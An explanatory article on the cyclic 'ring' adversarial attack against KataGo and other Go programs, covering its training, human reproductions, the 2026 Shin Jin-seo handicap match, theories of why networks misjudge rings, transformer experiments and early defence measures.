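The second adversary could not exploit passing, so it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring.

In a game that Pelrine analysed in detail, a patched KataGo played Black and searched 1,600 positions per move. Before move 10 it estimated its winning chance at above 90%, and a strong human in that position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group, dead by normal standards, in the top-left quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. From move 74 on, it gradually surrounded the ring of black stones that had formed around the dead group. Until the adversary's move 189,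 KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It did not play that move and lost the ring, and the last 109 moves did not affect the result. In other games too, KataGo's network usually predicted a near-certain win until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The adversary learned this plan in stages. Pelrine examined games from throughout its training and found no consistent strategy in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, it was surrounding large KataGo groups and leaving many of its own single stones open to capture nearby. KataGo failed to detect that its group was running out of liberties. This worked against the 2022 network without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. At around 270 million steps, the adversary began to target rings in most games, but it did not win consistently against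 heavy search until nearly 500 million.

While the adversary was learning to beat the 2022 network, its win rate fell against one of its weakest victims, a tiny early network. Pelrine thinks this happened because the early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them by chance saved the group under attack. The stronger network had learned not to make such moves.

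The final adversary always searched 600 positions per move. Its results against the original, unpatched 2022 network were as follows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Against the patched version, it won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. Because it did slightly better against the original, the patch cannot be the reason for its success.

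The games tend to be lopsided, because the adversary either captures the ring or loses nearly the whole board. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* has ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### How certain the results at high search are

The last two rows of the table depend on only 50 games each. If the adversary's true win rate is $p$, the share of wins in $N$ independent games has a standard error of

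$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is about 5.4 percentage points for 41 wins out of 50 and about 6.3 for 36 out of 50. The intervals in the table come from the exact binomial method, which Wang and colleagues use for their other results. At ten million visits, even the lower end of the interval for the adversary's win rate is above 50%.

The fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance, since the two intervals don't overlap. The fall from 82% to 72% could easily be. Its standard error is

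$$\sqrt{0.054^2 + 0.063^2} \approx 0.083$$

so the observed difference of 10 points is only 1.2 standard errors. The true change could be anything from a drop of about 26 points to a rise of about 6.

To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team split KataGo's search across 10 parallel threads in the match at one million visits and 1,024 in the match at ten million. For the same number of visits, more threads tend to make the program weaker. With fewer threads, KataGo would probably have been somewhat stronger at ten million visits and might have lost less often.

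Still, these are very large amounts of search. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 when it beat professionals. KataGo's developer said in the Reddit discussion, before the cyclic attack existed, that serious competitions typically use millions or tens of millions of visits per move. Gleave had asked a critic there whether wins at 600 visits would be convincing, or only wins at 10,000 to 100,000, and the cyclic attack later won at visit counts well above both.

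### What the cyclic attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, over a hundred times as much as the pass adversary. The cyclic adversary trained on only about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. Most of the compute went to running KataGo, because it searched tens of thousands of positions per move in every training game late in the curriculum.

An attack trained with less compute would have worked nearly as well. The table shows how successive versions of the adversary did against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

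| GPU-days of training | Share of KataGo's training (2023 estimate) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The shares depend on how much compute KataGo's own training used, which nobody recorded exactly. Wang and colleagues started from the known compute of an earlier run on company hardware. They assumed that each piece of training data from the volunteers took at least as much compute to produce as a piece from that run. This gave the minimum of 15,881 GPU-days, and hence the 14% share.

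In 2024 Tseng and colleagues refined the estimate of KataGo's training compute. They based it on the later part of the company's run, which already used larger networks, and added 25% to the compute per piece of data because the volunteers' games used more search. KataGo's total rose to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the adversary's compute to 10% of KataGo's. The newer figure is probably closer to the truth, since the older one was meant as a lower bound. By either estimate, training the adversary took much less compute than training KataGo, but it would still have taken about six years on a single V100 processor.

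### What more search did for each side

Against the patched program at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best when it examined between 128 and 600 positions per move. Examining more than 600 didn't help and may have hurt, so its strategy doesn't seem to depend on calculating further ahead.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary's falling win rates alone don't prove that KataGo handled rings any better. The adversary's model of its opponent becomes less accurate as the opponent searches more, so the adversary may have attacked less well. KataGo might also have built fewer rings for unrelated reasons. To separate these possibilities, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, trained against opponents using at most 256 visits, and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. At 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in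 all ten positions.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search does correct many of these mistakes, at a high price. Ten positions are a small sample, but the trend is clear.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting traps that were harder to detect. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the earlier version with 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at ten million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. A longer delay means KataGo has to search deeper to find the capture, and the number of possible continuations grows very quickly with depth.

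The team then took five games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary at one million visits, and again found the last position in each where it could have won. They gave KataGo one billion visits at each position, about a hundred times what computer tournaments typically use, and it chose a losing move in all five.

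## What happened when people used the attack

Tony Wang, the novice who beat both of the team's adversaries, had devised their search method. He won both of his games against the cyclic adversary, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, and both against the pass adversary, by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 points.

The test was not quite fair to the adversary. Its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and Wang doesn't play like KataGo. The researchers acknowledge this on *Human games*, a page of their website, but still expect that the adversary would lose with a correct model of Wang, because it already does badly against some other KataGo networks. Each adversary also played only two games. But the margins were wide, and Wang and colleagues report that novices beat the cyclic adversary again when the team let the public play it on the KGS server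 for a month.

### Learning the attack from game records

If such a weak player could carry out the plan, perhaps a person could too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, puts him at sixth dan when he was active, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess and below professional level.

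*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also gives a recipe for the attack:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's ring in turn. These outer stones don't need two eyes, but they must keep the ring from breaking out.
3. Fill the ring's liberties, even if an ordinary count suggests that the ring will win the race.

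The program usually plays elsewhere while this happens, often with the small, safe moves that Go programs choose when they calculate that they are far ahead. Some of its moves need an answer, so the attacker still has to play competent Go. According to the post, its readers probably couldn't carry out the attack. But the recipe contains no fixed sequence of moves, so a player who understands it can adapt when the program does something unexpected.

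Pelrine mainly played JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest bot then available on KGS. The team had no connection with it. He won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions. In the other game he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then gave the bot nine handicap stones and won again. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with nine handicap stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or program.

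| Program | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | not stated | 14 wins in 15 games |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones | not stated | a win |
| KataGo, tournament network | 100,000 | a win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | a win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | 6 wins in 9 games |

David Wu had trained the new KataGo network in the third row for a tournament, and the team thought it was at least as strong as the 2022 network. Luck can't plausibly explain Pelrine's win. On the rating scale used for the 2022 network, a weak professional would beat that network at 4,096 visits about once in a million games, and Pelrine's opponent used far more visits.

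His success rate is less certain. Winning 14 of 15 games is compatible with a true rate of 68% to 99.8%, and winning six of nine is compatible with a rate of 30% to 93%. He was also a strong player who had studied the attack closely, so his results don't show how often an average club player would succeed.

### The same weakness in other programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are separate programs that learned Go by self-play, as KataGo did. The team ran the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against both programs at superhuman settings. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

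One reader of the LessWrong post took these low rates as a sign that the flaw was specific to KataGo. The team replied that even 3.5% is far too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,245 and rank in the world's top 250. The adversary loses to a novice, and it won these games by capturing rings. The reader withdrew the objection.

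Wu agreed with the team. He had given test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. He thought the adversary's win rates fell mainly because it had trained only to beat KataGo, and that an adversary trained against one of the other programs would probably win consistently.

Pelrine's games support this explanation. He won six of nine against Leela Zero, while the adversary won about one in sixteen. The settings may have differed, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and Leela Zero kept replying differently. Pelrine could see what Leela Zero was doing and adjust. He also didn't need the network's outputs or many practice games. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could find a weakness in an open-source system and then use it against a closed one.

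Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team have used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have used it to beat several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone head start.

The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, another strong Chinese program. A Bilibili video shows that it misjudges prepared positions containing rings, as KataGo and FineArt do. The team pointed out that this doesn't prove anyone could reach such a position in a real game against Golaxy. The same doubt applied to Michael Dennis's hand-made position.

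One game record in which a person captures a huge ring from a strong program is enough to show that the weakness exists and that a person can exploit it, because ordinary play would almost never produce such a game. But one game can't establish a success rate. A player who tries 20 times and publishes the only win could leave the same public record as a player who wins every time. The program's settings also matter, because a bot running on a slow computer with little search is much easier to beat.

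### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

None of these games shows how KataGo does against the best human players when they play normally. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two handicap stones in every game of his match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026.

The organisers fixed the terms in advance, 이 (2026) reported in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. Shin and KataGo would play three games whatever the score. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move throughout. Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself. He said that beating a program in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth trying.

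KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The rules limited KataGo's time but not its visits, so its search can only be estimated. A powerful home computer needs over an hour for ten million visits, so it could make at most about 55,000 in 20 seconds, though four cards could manage more. The real number depends on the network, but it was very probably far above the few hundred visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

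| Game | Date | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo, by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin, by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin, by 11.5 points | 221 |

The two stones were worth about 17 or 18 points and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning before the first move. In the first game, KataGo surprised him in the opening. His estimated chance began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

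In the second game he deliberately steered into a long corner sequence that filled almost a quarter of the board by move 53, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. His estimated chance of winning later dropped to 89% during a fight in the centre, and he said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing. He played the decider even more cautiously. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a game with little fighting, in which Shin attacked at move 80, turned the attack into territory and then protected his lead.

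The reported terms neither forbid nor allow known exploits. Shin played a long corner sequence called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which had once been a known weakness of Go programs. The KataGo researchers said in 2023 that developers had already dealt with it. Shin's estimated chance of winning stayed at 99% while he played the sequence, so it doesn't seem to have provoked a blunder.

The accounts of the match don't describe a ring attack either. The margins also don't suggest one, since the cyclic adversary typically wins by far more. KataGo's developers had started to train it on ring positions in December 2022, so the 2023 method might not have worked. Shin most likely won by playing very good Go with a head start.

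This was still a considerable achievement. KataGo had dominated professionals in two-stone games, according to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, and before the match many people in Korean Go would have counted a single win as a success. Three games are too few to show exactly what handicap would make the contest even. But the result and Shin's own view of games without a handicap fit the estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human in ordinary play.

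The best player in the world received two stones from KataGo and won two games out of three, while Pelrine, an amateur, gave it nine stones and won. They faced different versions of KataGo three years apart, so these results don't show exactly how many stones the attack is worth. Even so, knowing about one weakness made a much bigger difference than the gap in skill between the two men.

Some headlines left out the handicap. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) announced that Shin was the first human to break through KataGo's wall, although its summary mentions the two stones. In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opened by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had beaten it without a handicap more than three years earlier. Readers who saw only these headlines might conclude that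 people had caught up with Go programs in normal play, which Shin denied.

### Ke Jie's remarks

In August 2026, a month after the match, Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be stupid. Ke, an eight-time world champion, had lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks.

Ke explained that researchers had used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. The person plays messy moves, the program follows along, and the person gradually wears it down. He said this could work even after giving the program nine stones. He called it finding a bug rather than winning through real strength, and he was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it then.

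Much of this, including the nine stones, matches the published results. But Ke made these remarks in a livestream, they reached print second-hand, and he presented no games to support them. The account also treats AlphaGo and today's programs as the same. AlphaGo belongs to the same family as the programs that misjudge rings, so it may well have had the weakness, but there is no public record of anyone trying the attack on it. "Messy" is also a misleading description of the cyclic attack, which looks aimless only to someone who doesn't know the plan.

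### Is a program superhuman if people can beat it?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that if strong human players can reliably beat the best programs, those programs are not superhuman. An early version of the post went further and said that Go had been "unsolved". The author changed the title after readers objected that nobody had ever solved Go in the technical sense, which means working out the result of perfect play.

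Another reader argued that people hadn't really beaten KataGo, because they had carried out a strategy that a program discovered with a great deal of computation. The author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. If a player studies Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in one of his favourite openings and wins with it, the player has beaten Carlsen. The same would be true if a friend or an opening book had supplied the idea.

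The reader answered that the team had done much more than study old games, and that if someone found a winning trick by playing millions of games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen, it would be debatable who had beaten him. The author replied that nobody can memorise millions of variations, so the computer has to provide an idea simple enough to learn, and the player still has to apply it in new positions.

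Pelrine adapted the plan to opponents that the adversary itself could rarely beat. But the weakness was hard to discover. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had played and studied with KataGo for years without using the cyclic attack.

On the other side, "superhuman" can describe how well a program plays ordinary games. Wu didn't defend the word in his replies to the post, and he thought the flaw was general to programs built and trained like KataGo. But he also estimated that large rings in real danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, which supports this use of the word. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even if a program lost every game that contained such a ring, its score against an equal opponent would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or less than one Elo point.

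Both sides therefore accept the same facts, and they disagree about whether "superhuman" should refer to average or worst-case performance. Under a strict worst-case meaning, only a perfect player would qualify, because any other player could lose to some opponent. The post's author avoids this problem by counting a weakness only if people can learn to exploit it reliably. The average-case meaning is too lenient, because a program can meet it and still lose to an opponent who has learned the winning method. It is clearer to say that KataGo is superhuman against players who don't know its weaknesses and that, in early 2023, it was not superhuman against a strong player who did.

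People might also fail this stricter test if anyone could run it on them. Optical illusions and stage magic fool nearly everyone, and con artists use methods that work on many victims. Nobody has trained a program against a top professional whose memory resets after each game. After millions of such games, a program might find a type of position in which the professional always makes the same mistake, and a good amateur might be able to learn to exploit it.

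There is reason to doubt that an exploit against a human champion would be as simple as the cyclic attack. Go professionals have competed for money and titles for centuries, so they have had strong incentives to look for such tricks. Good preparation does win games, but there is no known way for a beginner to beat a champion by legal moves alone. The post's author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. Still, no one has been able to search a human mind as thoroughly as the team searched KataGo, so the lack of known examples is only moderate evidence that no such exploit exists.

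The clearer difference is that a professional who lost a large ring this way would remember it, and other professionals would hear about it. They might not understand the trick at once, and might even fall for it again, but they could at least become suspicious when the pattern reappeared. Someone who knows an optical illusion can likewise measure the lines even though they still look unequal.

A program with a fixed network can't learn from its losses. Every copy of the network starts each game with the same misjudgement until the developers retrain it. JBXKata005 lost 14 of 15 games to Pelrine and was no better prepared for the last game than for the first.

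## Why the programs misjudge rings of stones

A program has many chances to save a ring before losing it. In one of Pelrine's wins, which Wang and colleagues show in diagrams, he played White against Leela Zero, which searched 100,000 positions per move. By move 61 he had set up a small group towards the top right, and Leela Zero's stones began to close around it. After move 95 he chose not to play a safe connecting move and instead tried to surround the program's stones from outside, which he had done by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it did not do so in time. By move 199 it had lost the ring, and it resigned.

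Tseng and colleagues describe the simplest defence against most ring attacks, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The inside group has few liberties and can't prevent this. Capturing it leaves empty points next to the ring, which give the ring new liberties and may become eyes. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can find a correct defence virtually every time.

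Even when KataGo beat the cyclic adversary, it showed little sign of recognising the danger. Pelrine examined ten of these wins, with KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, KataGo had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo saved the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another of its groups. But most of these moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game with a large lead, so KataGo may have saved its rings by accident.

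### What happens inside the network

In the games it loses, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the size of this error with a standard penalty, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the program gave to the actual result. A program that always answers 50% pays 0.69 per prediction. One that gives itself a 99% chance and then loses pays

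$$-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$$

In the lost games, KataGo's average penalty at 4,096 visits stayed well above its level in self-play for most of the game. It came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end, and many games go on long after the capture. The adversary's estimates of the result changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

To find out whether the ring itself causes the error, the team compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, from a real game against KataGo, they changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This altered the score by at most one point and did not change the best next moves, the number of liberties of any stone, or which groups were alive. A person would judge the two positions the same way, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluate them very differently.

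The researchers then looked for the layer where the network's internal calculations diverge between the ring and the broken ring. The 2022 network passes a position through about 40 layers, each with 256 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the two positions. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference.

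The same channels stood out in a position the team built by hand and, more faintly, in a pair of positions where the ring was safe. The researchers then moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, without closing the ring. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they don't react to just any small change.

Two later networks had been trained on ring positions to help repair the weakness. When the researchers gave the newer one the same ring position, its layer 26 differed from the 2022 network's in the same channels. The difference resembled the one that appears when someone breaks the ring. This suggests that the extra training changed the part of the calculation that goes wrong.

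However, layer 26 may only be where the error becomes most visible. When whole layers are compared, the retrained networks start to differ noticeably from the older ones at around layer 16, and differ more strongly at layers 21 and 22. The study used only a handful of positions, and the researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, so they found a good place to look for the cause but did not establish what it is.

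### David Wu's explanation

Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that the network learned a way of adding up liberties that works on groups that branch like a tree but not on rings. KataGo's 2022 network is mainly convolutional, so most of its layers calculate the new numbers for a point from the old numbers at that point and its close neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to travel along a group over many layers. On a ring, the information can travel all the way round to where it started. On this account, the network may then count the same liberties again, because it has no way to exclude those it has already counted.

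A toy version shows what would go wrong. Number the stones of a group in order, and let $l_i$ be the number of liberties credited to stone $i$, with each liberty credited to only one stone. At every step, each stone passes a running total to the next:

$$m_{i\to i+1} = l_i + m_{i-1\to i}$$

A second set of totals runs in the opposite direction. At each stone, the program estimates the group's liberties by adding that stone's own liberties to the two totals that reach it.

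In a line of 20 stones that share two liberties, the totals start at the ends, and once they have travelled the full length, the estimate at every stone is two, which is correct. If the same stones form a ring, each total has gone round twice after 40 steps and counted both liberties twice. A stone with no liberty of its own then receives four from each direction, which makes its estimate eight. The estimate keeps growing with every further lap, so a group two moves from capture looks very safe.

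Nobody has found this procedure inside KataGo, and its simplest version, in which the network miscounts liberties, can't be the whole explanation. KataGo's inputs already mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and an ordinary algorithm calculates these marks correctly, even for rings. The network therefore doesn't need to count liberties when a group is nearly out of them. A faulty count could still mislead the network earlier, while the group has more than three. The same double counting could also affect how it judges eyes, or a more general estimate of a group's safety.

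*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that Wu's theory can't be the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the theory. If KataGo solves such problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one, the ring must be causing the failures, not the inside liberties.

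Wu's reply is convincing about the trigger, and the one-stone comparisons support it. The comparisons are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because other faulty methods might also fail on rings. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, left open whether anyone could find a liberty-counting mechanism that explains the attack. In a reply there, Wu said his hypothesis was more likely than not to be roughly right.

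### Rare positions and limited search

A simpler explanation is that rings were rare in KataGo's training. This fits Wu's estimate that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. If self-play resembles natural play in this respect, the 57 million games used to train the 2022 network included at most about 57,000 with such a ring. Even that many would have had little influence among so many other games. Large groups also often survive for other reasons, and then a faulty method of judging them still gives the right answer, so training has no error to correct.

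Rarity alone doesn't explain the error, though. A position with a broken ring is just as unusual as one with a closed ring, since the two differ by a single stone, yet the network's judgement changes sharply between them. KataGo also plays well in many other positions it has never seen. Rarity is a good explanation of why training didn't remove a faulty method, but a full explanation of the error also has to identify that method, as Wu tries to do.

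Another possible cause is a horizon problem, in which a program overlooks a disaster too far ahead for its search to reach. This plays some part, since the final adversary learned to set longer traps. But Pelrine found six traps that caught KataGo at 1,600 visits even though the ring's capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, and tested how much search KataGo needed to choose a correct move.

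| Visits | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 of 6 |

KataGo had not solved the last position at one million visits, but it did at 2.5 million. Looking three moves ahead is normally easy for a program that examines thousands of positions. The search probably missed these captures because the network guides which moves it examines. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will use its visits elsewhere.

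The one-stone comparisons are also evidence against a pure horizon problem. The researchers ran the network without search, and changing the stone did not change how many moves away the capture was. The network makes its mistake before search begins, and limited search explains only why KataGo fails to correct it.

### A Go program without convolutions

Every program known to be vulnerable to the attack probably used a convolutional network, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images. Their network divides the board into patches of two points by two. In every layer, each patch can draw on information from every other patch, so information can pass directly from one side of a ring to the other instead of moving from neighbour to neighbour.

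The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and method of training, and replaced only the middle of the network. The program learned entirely from its own games. It started with four layers and moved to eight and then 16 as the smaller networks stopped improving quickly. Tseng and colleagues put the training cost at 563 GPU-days. (The actual run took 1,247 because of an inefficient setting, which they corrected for in the estimate.)

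This program won two of its three games against professionals. Its estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It was much weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but strong enough for the test to be meaningful.

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary loses to novices and had trained only against KataGo. The researchers then trained it further against the transformer, at up to 2,048 visits. After this training, it won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the most search the adversary had faced in training.

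*Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one of these wins. The adversary had built its inside group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. The transformer captured the inside group at move 255, which is normally the right idea, but the adversary then built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

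Pelrine also used a ring attack to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, without computer help. He focused on giving his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to escape. This was the easiest of the newer attacks he reproduced by hand.

Training the retuned adversary took 2,632 GPU-days in total, more than four and a half times as much as training the transformer. The retuning alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training, and with that much computation an attacker could have come close to training a similar Go program from scratch. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that transformers are easy to exploit. It is much more useful for understanding the cause of the flaw, because the retuned adversary still wins by capturing rings and the original adversary wins some games despite being a very weak player.

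Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by self-play with similar settings, as a control. The retuned adversary beat it easily too, so the flaw was not peculiar to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger at ordinary Go. The researchers saw no sign that further self-play was correcting the problem. The transformer seemed slightly harder to exploit than a convolutional network of the same strength.

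The retuned adversary beat the transformer on boards as small as 13 by 13. This is evidence against the objection that 16 layers may be too few, even for a transformer, to work out the state of a large ring. If they were, the program should do much better on small boards, where there is less to work out. The researchers also built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board, in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer put White's average winning chance at 79.9%, but at only 1.7% after they changed one stone to break the ring. At 2,048 visits, its estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might still solve the problem.

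These results show that networks without convolutions can also misjudge rings. KataGo's self-play has since moved to transformers, and there is no reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. But the cause could still be a faulty local method. A transformer can use information from the whole board, but it doesn't have to. If passing information between neighbouring stones gives the right answer in nearly every training game, a transformer may learn to do that too.

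Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is now a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

### A mixed network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reported better results from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers than from a purely convolutional network of the same depth, ten blocks. Both networks learned by imitating a million games between strong human players on the server Tygem.

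The researchers took 24 of Wang and colleagues' games that contained rings and had each network predict who would own the stones at the end. Predictions were on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a fully confident wrong prediction had a squared error of 4. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If every prediction had been fully confident, these averages would mean the networks were wrong about 65% and 27% of the time.

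Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, 30 from each of 24 openings in which the ring was already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network also judged ladders more accurately, at 80% compared with 59% for the convolutional network. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result may depend on a stone on the far side. So transformer layers do seem to help a network combine information over long distances.

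| Network | Learned from | Adversary | Adversary's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 512 visits | self-play | original | 2.5% |
| Transformer, 65,536 visits | self-play | retuned | 78% |
| Small convolutional | human games | original, ring already built | 70.4% |
| Small mixed | human games | original, ring already built | 23.9% |

However, this test is weaker than the one by Tseng and colleagues, because nobody retrained the adversary to beat the mixed network. The pure transformer looked even safer against a fixed adversary, but then lost 78% of its games to one that had adapted. The adversary's 23.9% success rate against the mixed network could rise in the same way.

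The mixed network was also small, and Ju and colleagues measured its strength against early KataGo networks of about the same size, so the result may not carry over to superhuman programs. Finally, the 720 games came from only 24 openings, 30 from each. Games from the same opening are not fully independent tests of whether a network judges rings correctly, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the roughly three percentage points the researchers report.

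The purely convolutional network had never played against itself, yet it also misjudged most of the rings. It was a fairly weak player, so some of its losses may have had ordinary causes, but its large errors about who owned the stones are harder to explain that way. Self-play may therefore not be necessary for the flaw either. The human games probably resemble the self-play games in that rings in danger are rare in both.

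### What remains unexplained

The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Networks learn a quick way of judging groups that fails on large rings, this flaw almost never loses them an ordinary game, and the search can't correct the error because the same network guides it. There is some evidence for each part, but no one has traced how a network gets from the stones on the board to the wrong estimate. It is therefore uncertain whether the network counts the same liberties several times or makes some other mistake that rings happen to trigger.

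It isn't clear what the network treats as a ring. In the one-stone comparisons, breaking the ring sharply changed the network's judgement. But in the game Pelrine analysed most closely, against the cyclic adversary, KataGo misjudged a ring that was still missing a stone. Perhaps the network treats stones as connected when the opponent can't easily separate them, which would be sensible in ordinary play. Nobody has tested how large a gap has to be before the network stops making this mistake.

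The effects of the network's design and its training are also hard to separate. Tseng and colleagues changed the design but kept self-play. Ju and colleagues used human games, but with small networks and a fixed adversary. A more informative experiment would be to train several strong programs with the same type of network but different kinds of opponents, and then train a new adversary against each. If self-play causes the errors, the programs with more varied opponents should misjudge rings less often. If they misjudge rings just as often, the cause is more likely something that many kinds of networks learn from any large collection of ordinary games.

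## Attempts to defend the programs

Developers can train a network on more rings without knowing exactly why it misjudges them. David Wu began doing this with KataGo in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the resulting networks and also tried a much more intensive defence of their own.

The researchers expected Go to be an easy case for defence because KataGo was very strong, the attacker had limited options, and the ring attack was a clear first target. That attack is consistent enough for people to recognise it, copy it and teach a novice to stop it. Nobody had designed the original programs to withstand such attacks, so simple improvements were probably possible.

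### Measuring robustness by computing cost

Exploitability is no help in comparing defences, because almost any imperfect Go program has the worst possible score. Tseng and colleagues measured computing instead. Training-compute robustness is the least computing that anyone would need to train a winning adversary. For a victim $\pi$ and a target win rate $q$, it is

$$R_q(\pi)=\min_{\sigma}\,\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ wins at least a share } q \text{ of its games against } \pi\,\}$$

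where $C(\sigma)$ is the cost of training the adversary $\sigma$, which may use no more computing per move than the victim.

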